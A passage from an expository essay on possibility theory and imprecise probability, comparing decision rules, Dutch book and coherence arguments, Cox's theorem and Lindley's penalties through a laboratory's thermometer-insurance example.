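Under the worst-case rule, the laboratory values the risk at 6 and buys the insurance. A weighted rule, usually credited to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, puts a weight β on the worse end of the range and 1 − β on the better end. Under this rule, the laboratory values the risk at 6β and buys the insurance if β is above 2/3. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, compares the two actions directly and prefers one only if its expected advantage is positive under every probability in the range. Insuring leaves the laboratory 6 better off if the batch spoils and 4 worse off if it does not. Its expected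 advantage runs from −4 to 2, so under Walley's rule the laboratory prefers neither action.

| Rule | Possibility of spoiling 0.6 | Total ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | insures for any premium below 6 | insures for any premium below 10 |
| Weighted | insures for any premium below 6β | insures for any premium below 10β |
| Walley's | no preference between 0 and 6 | no preference between 0 and 10 |

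Under total ignorance, only the best and worst outcomes matter, and the choice between actions depends entirely on the decision rule. The weighted rule gives a definite answer only because someone has chosen β. Walley considers methods that force a full ranking somewhat arbitrary, and thinks that more than one action may be reasonable when the information is poor. The laboratory must still decide whether to sign the policy, but knowing that the evidence does not justify either choice gives it a good reason to test the thermometer first.

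The same approach works for losses of several sizes. The experienced colleague gave a thermometer's error possibility 1 up to 1 °C, 0.4 from 1 to 2 °C and 0.1 from 2 to 3 °C. Suppose errors in these ranges cause losses of 0, 5 and 20. A loss of at least 5 has possibility 0.4, and a loss of 20, which adds another 15, has possibility 0.1. The largest expected loss is therefore 5 × 0.4 + 15 × 0.1 = 3.5. The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 satisfy every bound and give this expected loss.

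The worst-case rule and the weighted rule have to be applied to all of a person's risks together, because valuing each risk separately can give the wrong total. Suppose a ball is red, blue or green, and a person who knows nothing else about its colour owes 10 if it is red, 10 if it is blue and 10 if it is green. The person is certain to owe 10. Valued separately, the three debts cost 5 each under the weighted rule with β = 1/2, and 10 each under the worst-case rule, so the person would pay up to 15 or 30 to be rid of a debt of 10.

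### The Dutch book

Bayesians have a more general version of this trap, the Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket on a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person's degree of belief in the claim is the price they consider fair for the ticket, meaning they would either buy or sell at that price. If the person's prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can choose bets that guarantee them a loss.

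Possibilities fail this test. Somebody who knows nothing about A gives both A and not-A possibility 1. If they treat these as fair prices, they will pay up to 2 for two tickets that together return exactly 1. The laboratory would pay 1.6 for its pair. Necessities fail in the opposite direction, since the laboratory would sell its two tickets for 0 and 0.4 and then have to pay out 1.

The usual reply, which the mathematician Robin Giles proposed in 1982, treats a possibility as a lower limit on selling prices and a necessity as an upper limit on buying prices. The laboratory sells a ticket on "spoils" only for more than 0.6 and never pays for one. It sells a ticket on "does not spoil" only for more than 1 and pays up to 0.4 for one. The laboratory now pays at most 0.4 to buy both tickets and receives at least 1.6 for selling both, so an opponent can't profit from either trade. At prices between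 0 and 0.6, the theory lets the laboratory choose whether to trade in "spoils".

The Dutch book argument therefore depends on the assumption that everybody has one price at which they would take either side of a bet. Walley calls this the Bayesian dogma of precision and finds none of the arguments for it compelling. A Bayesian can reply that a person who has to take a side will reveal a single price. But a forced choice shows only which side the person took, and that choice need not reflect a belief they already held.

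### Coherent upper probabilities

Coherence is a stronger requirement than avoiding a certain loss. It also requires that no combination of the person's other bets already commits them to a better price than the one they quote. Possibilities meet this requirement too. To show this for any claim A, it is enough to find a probability distribution that respects all the bounds and gives A a probability of exactly Π(A). With finitely many candidates, one can put probability Π(A) on the most possible member of A and the rest on a candidate with possibility 1. An event that contains the second candidate has possibility 1, and an event that contains only the first has possibility at least Π(A), so both respect their bounds.

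The proof needs a candidate with possibility 1, and Miranda and de Cooman (2001), in *Independent products of numerical possibility measures*, note that possibilities are coherent selling prices exactly when the largest is 1. If the largest were 0.9, the person would sell a ticket on "the truth is somewhere on my list" for 0.95 and have to pay out 1. Leaving out the rescaling was one way to prevent possibilities from rising after an update, but it allows this loss. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) gives the same condition in terms of sets of distributions, where a supremum of 1 guarantees that at least one distribution respects all the bounds.

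Coherence permits the maximum rule but does not require it. If two unrelated claims each have an upper probability of 1/2, any upper probability from 1/2 to 1 for "at least one is true" is coherent, but the maximum rule always gives 1/2. The rule also limits which judgements a possibility function can represent. In Walley's example, somebody judges that a win in a football match is improbable, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The probability of a win then lies between 1/3 and 1/2. No possibility function can represent both bounds, because a claim with a possibility below 1 has necessity 0.

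The maximum rule also conflicts with independence. Suppose two thermometers each have possibility 0.7 of reading high, and that learning about either one would not change the prices for the other. Let p be the probability that both read high. If the second reads high, the first does so with probability at most 0.7, so the second must read high with probability at least p/0.7. By the same argument, so must the first. The probability that at least one reads high is therefore at least 2p/0.7 − p. The maximum rule caps this probability at 0.7, so p can be at most 0.377. The product rule gives "both high" a possibility of 0.49, which is too high to be a coherent price under these assumptions. Miranda and de Cooman prove this bound in general.

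Necessities can also be too high. In another of Walley's examples, two witnesses, each credible to degree 1/2, give independent reports of different events. Three other ways of modelling the evidence give a lower probability of 1/4 that both events happened. Any joint possibility function gives a necessity of 1/2, because the necessity that two claims are both true always equals the smaller of their separate necessities. A bettor who relied on that necessity would pay twice as much for a bet that both events happened.

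### Prices before and after the data

A person who bets both before and after seeing data faces a harder test. Suppose a ten-sided die is either fair, with possibility 1, or loaded so that one particular face always comes up. There are ten ways to load it, each with possibility 0.5. "The die is loaded" then has possibility 0.5, so the bettor will sell, for 0.51, a ticket that pays 1 if the die is loaded.

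The owner rolls a 7. A fair die gives this result with probability 0.1 and a die loaded for 7 gives it with probability 1, so the products of prior and likelihood are 0.1 and 0.5. The update rule divides both by the larger, so "fair" now has possibility 0.2 and "loaded" has necessity 0.8. The owner will now pay 0.79 to buy the ticket back, for a loss of 0.28. The same happens whichever face comes up, so the opponent knows before the roll that the trade will succeed. With the trick coin from the discussion of updating, the possibility of the set also rose on every outcome, but by too little for anybody to exploit. A Bayesian who starts from the same proportions gives "loaded" a probability of 5/6 both before and after the roll.

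The cause is again the supremum, which picks out the die loaded to give the observed result. Walley found the same fault in Dempster's rule, using an example in which the evidence is partly random. A number from 1 to 10,000 comes from a uniform distribution with probability 0.99 and from an unknown source with probability 0.01. Whatever number is observed, the rule then gives the uniform distribution a probability below 0.01, because it treats the 0.01 as if all of it had fallen on that number, when it could have fallen anywhere.

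This is consistent with Walley and de Cooman's theorem that the product rule can be coherent, because their theorem describes the rolls by a possibility function too. A fair die would then give every face possibility 1, and rolling a 7 would leave "fair" at 1 and "loaded" at 0.5. The owner would be safe from the opponent but would have learned nothing against the fair die. The loss comes from combining a supremum over dice with ordinary probabilities for the rolls, and Houssineau's method relies on that combination to learn from random data.

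In his 2026 lecture, Houssineau admits that the updated measure is not coherent. One reason is that it values a bet by multiplying the loss under each candidate by the candidate's possibility and taking the largest product. For the losses of 0, 5 and 20, this gives max(0, 0.4 × 5, 0.1 × 20) = 2 instead of 3.5. Adding a fee of 5 that is due whatever happens changes the losses to 5, 10 and 25 and the largest product to 5, so the fee raises the valuation by only 3. De Cooman and Dirk Aeyels, in *Supremum preserving upper probabilities*, found that valuations of this form fail the coherence test. The fee raises every valuation by its full amount only if all the possibilities are 0 or 1.

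Houssineau's repair uses this exception. It keeps only the candidates whose weights exceed a threshold ε, ignores those weights, and takes the largest expected loss among the candidates, so a fee of 5 raises the valuation by exactly 5. As with the coin's range, the valuation depends on ε. For the same three losses, it is 20 if ε is 0.05, 5 if ε is 0.2, and 0 if ε is 0.5. Like the repair for coverage, this is an extra step after computing the raw posterior.

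The repair makes the new prices coherent with one another, but not necessarily with the prices the person quoted before the data. After the roll of 7, a threshold of 0.1 keeps both "fair" and "loaded for 7", so the person pays nothing for the ticket and is safe. A threshold of 0.25 drops "fair", and the person would pay nearly 1 for a ticket that they sold for 0.51. Somebody who starts from the constant function is protected until the first data lower some possibilities, because until then they have sold no ticket for less than 1.

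Possibility functions can be updated coherently, but doing so can discard useful information. Walley describes Mary's age, given only that she is young, by a function that is 1 up to age 15 and falls in a straight line to 0 at 40. If we learn that Mary is at least 5, the most cautious coherent rule gives possibility 1 to every age from 5 up to 40, so 39 becomes as possible as 10. This happens because the original function was consistent with Mary certainly being under 5, so it put no limit on the probabilities of ages from 5 up to 40 if she was not. The product rule leaves the curve unchanged from 5 upwards, which Walley finds arguably more reasonable. Someone who only makes decisions after the data arrive loses little by using the product rule, but an insurer who trades throughout has good reason to avoid it.

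### Cox's theorem

Some arguments for probability do not involve betting. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox gave one that starts from a few conditions on degrees of plausibility. He assumed that the plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a real number, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" is some function F of the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.

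The two ways of building up "A and B and C" must give the same plausibility, so F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)). If F is also strictly increasing, it must be multiplication after some rescaling of the plausibilities. The condition on "not A" then fixes the scale so that the plausibilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, which gives the rules of probability. Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 that the original conditions are not enough to prove this when there are only finitely many statements, and others have proposed extra conditions to fix the problem.

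Possibility fails Cox's condition that the plausibility of "not A" be a function of the plausibility of A. In the machinist's table, "at most 103 mm" and "102 or 103 mm" both have possibility 1, but their opposites have possibilities 0.3 and 0.6. The necessity and possibility of a statement together determine both values for its opposite, but Cox requires a single number. The minimum rule for combining evidence also violates the condition that F be strictly increasing.

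Lindley (1990) concluded from proofs of this kind that the rules of combination "cannot be left to whim or fancy" and must be those of probability. A defender of possibility can accept the proof but reject its first condition, that belief is one number. Under that condition any two statements are comparable, so the statement that "kichwa" means "head" must be more plausible than heads on a tested coin, less plausible or equally plausible. Someone who knows no Swahili may accept none of the three. Defenders of probability answer that people have to rank options whenever they act. This is true, but the laboratory can choose to insure without ranking every statement about its thermometer.

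The five requirements of Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, which lead to the product rule, represent a belief as a whole possibility function instead of one number. Neither set of axioms can settle the dispute, because each assumes a definition of belief.

### Lindley's penalties

In 1982 Lindley gave an argument that uses penalties and needs neither betting nor a rule for "and". A person states a number x for each claim and receives a penalty of g₁(x) if the claim is true and g₀(x) if it is false. The squared penalty, for example, is (1 − x)² for a true claim and x² for a false one.

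Suppose the laboratory states its possibilities, 0.6 for "spoils" and 1 for "does not spoil". The total penalty is 0.16 + 1 = 1.16 if the batch spoils and 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 if it does not. Stating 0.3 and 0.7 instead would reduce the penalty to 0.98 if the batch spoils and 0.18 if it does not.

Changing the penalty does not rescue possibilities. For each x, let

T(x) = g₀′(x) / (g₀′(x) − g₁′(x)),

which is the probability at which stating x minimises the expected penalty. For the squared penalty, T(x) = x. Lindley showed, for a wide class of penalties, that a person can avoid paying more than necessary in every case only if the transformed numbers T(x) obey the rules of probability. For a claim and its opposite, they must add up to 1. When a claim and its opposite both have possibility 1, this requires T(1) = 1/2. Every claim with a possibility below 1 has an opposite with possibility 1, so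 T must be 1/2 for these claims as well, even for one with possibility 0. But a sensible penalty makes T(0) equal to 0. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, extends the argument to several non-classical logics, where the transformed numbers must still have a probabilistic structure.

Lindley's argument, like Cox's theorem, assumes that the person states one number for each claim. The laboratory's 0.6 is an upper bound, so penalising it as a best estimate is a mistake, much like treating a selling price as a fair price in the Dutch book argument. A critic can still fairly ask what would count as doing well with a pair of numbers. One answer is the coverage of the level sets, but this requires assumptions about repeated trials that Lindley's penalties don't need.

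### Possibility for belief, probability for action

Dubois and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a person holds beliefs as a possibility function and converts it to a single probability distribution only when they have to act. This reverses the earlier conversion from betting odds to beliefs. The laboratory commits 0.4 of its belief to "does not spoil", and the remaining 0.6 covers both outcomes. Splitting the 0.6 evenly gives "spoils" a probability of 0.3, so the expected loss is 3 and the laboratory does not insure. The resulting probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, are the same ones that had a lower squared penalty than the possibilities.

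But splitting the belief evenly brings back the problem with the cube. If the laboratory lists "reads too high" and "reads too low" as separate ways to spoil the batch, each with possibility 0.6, the 0.6 of belief is now split among three outcomes. The probability of spoiling rises to 0.4 and the expected loss to 4, which equals the premium. Listing two ways for the batch to survive instead would lower the expected loss to 2. The laboratory's evidence is the same in all three cases, so the decision depends on how the laboratory lists the outcomes.

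### Would a sensible prior do?

A Bayesian can ask why possibility functions are needed. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) claimed that probability can do better anything that the rival theories can do. In *The philosophy of statistics*, Lindley (2000) still held that statistical inference rests on probability alone. In the laboratory's case, a Bayesian would ask how often thermometers of this age are off by more than 1 °C. If about one in five are, the expected loss is about 2, so insurance at 4 is a bad buy. A hundred laboratories in this position that followed the worst-case rule would pay 400 to avoid losses of about 200.

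This is a good argument when the frequency is known, and a possibility function that ignored such a record would describe the evidence poorly. The case is less clear when the frequency is unknown. Suppose one reasonable expert would give a probability of 0.25 and another 0.5. The expected losses are then 2.5, which is below the premium, and 5, which is above it. Their average, 3.75, is below the premium, so the laboratory would not insure, but the margin depends on weighting the experts equally. A Bayesian can report both figures as a sensitivity analysis, but this amounts to using a set of distributions, and the laboratory again has a range of expected losses that contains the premium.

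Walley makes a similar complaint about automatic priors. For the football match, maximising entropy gives win, draw and loss a probability of 1/3 each. It gives the same probabilities for a match about which nobody knows anything, so the three judgements have no effect on the result. His conclusion does not favour possibility either, because he thinks only general upper and lower expectations are flexible enough for the most common kinds of uncertainty.

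Another advantage for Bayesians is that free evidence never makes their decisions worse by their own estimate. For the coin that may be a trick coin, a ticket on "fair" has a necessity of 0.1 before the toss and 0 after it, however the coin lands. Someone who follows the worst-case rule would therefore pay up to 0.1 to avoid seeing a free toss. A Bayesian with the same proportions values the ticket at 0.36 both before and after the toss, and so has no reason to avoid seeing it. Starting from the constant function avoids the problem for the first toss, since every necessity starts at 0 and cannot fall.
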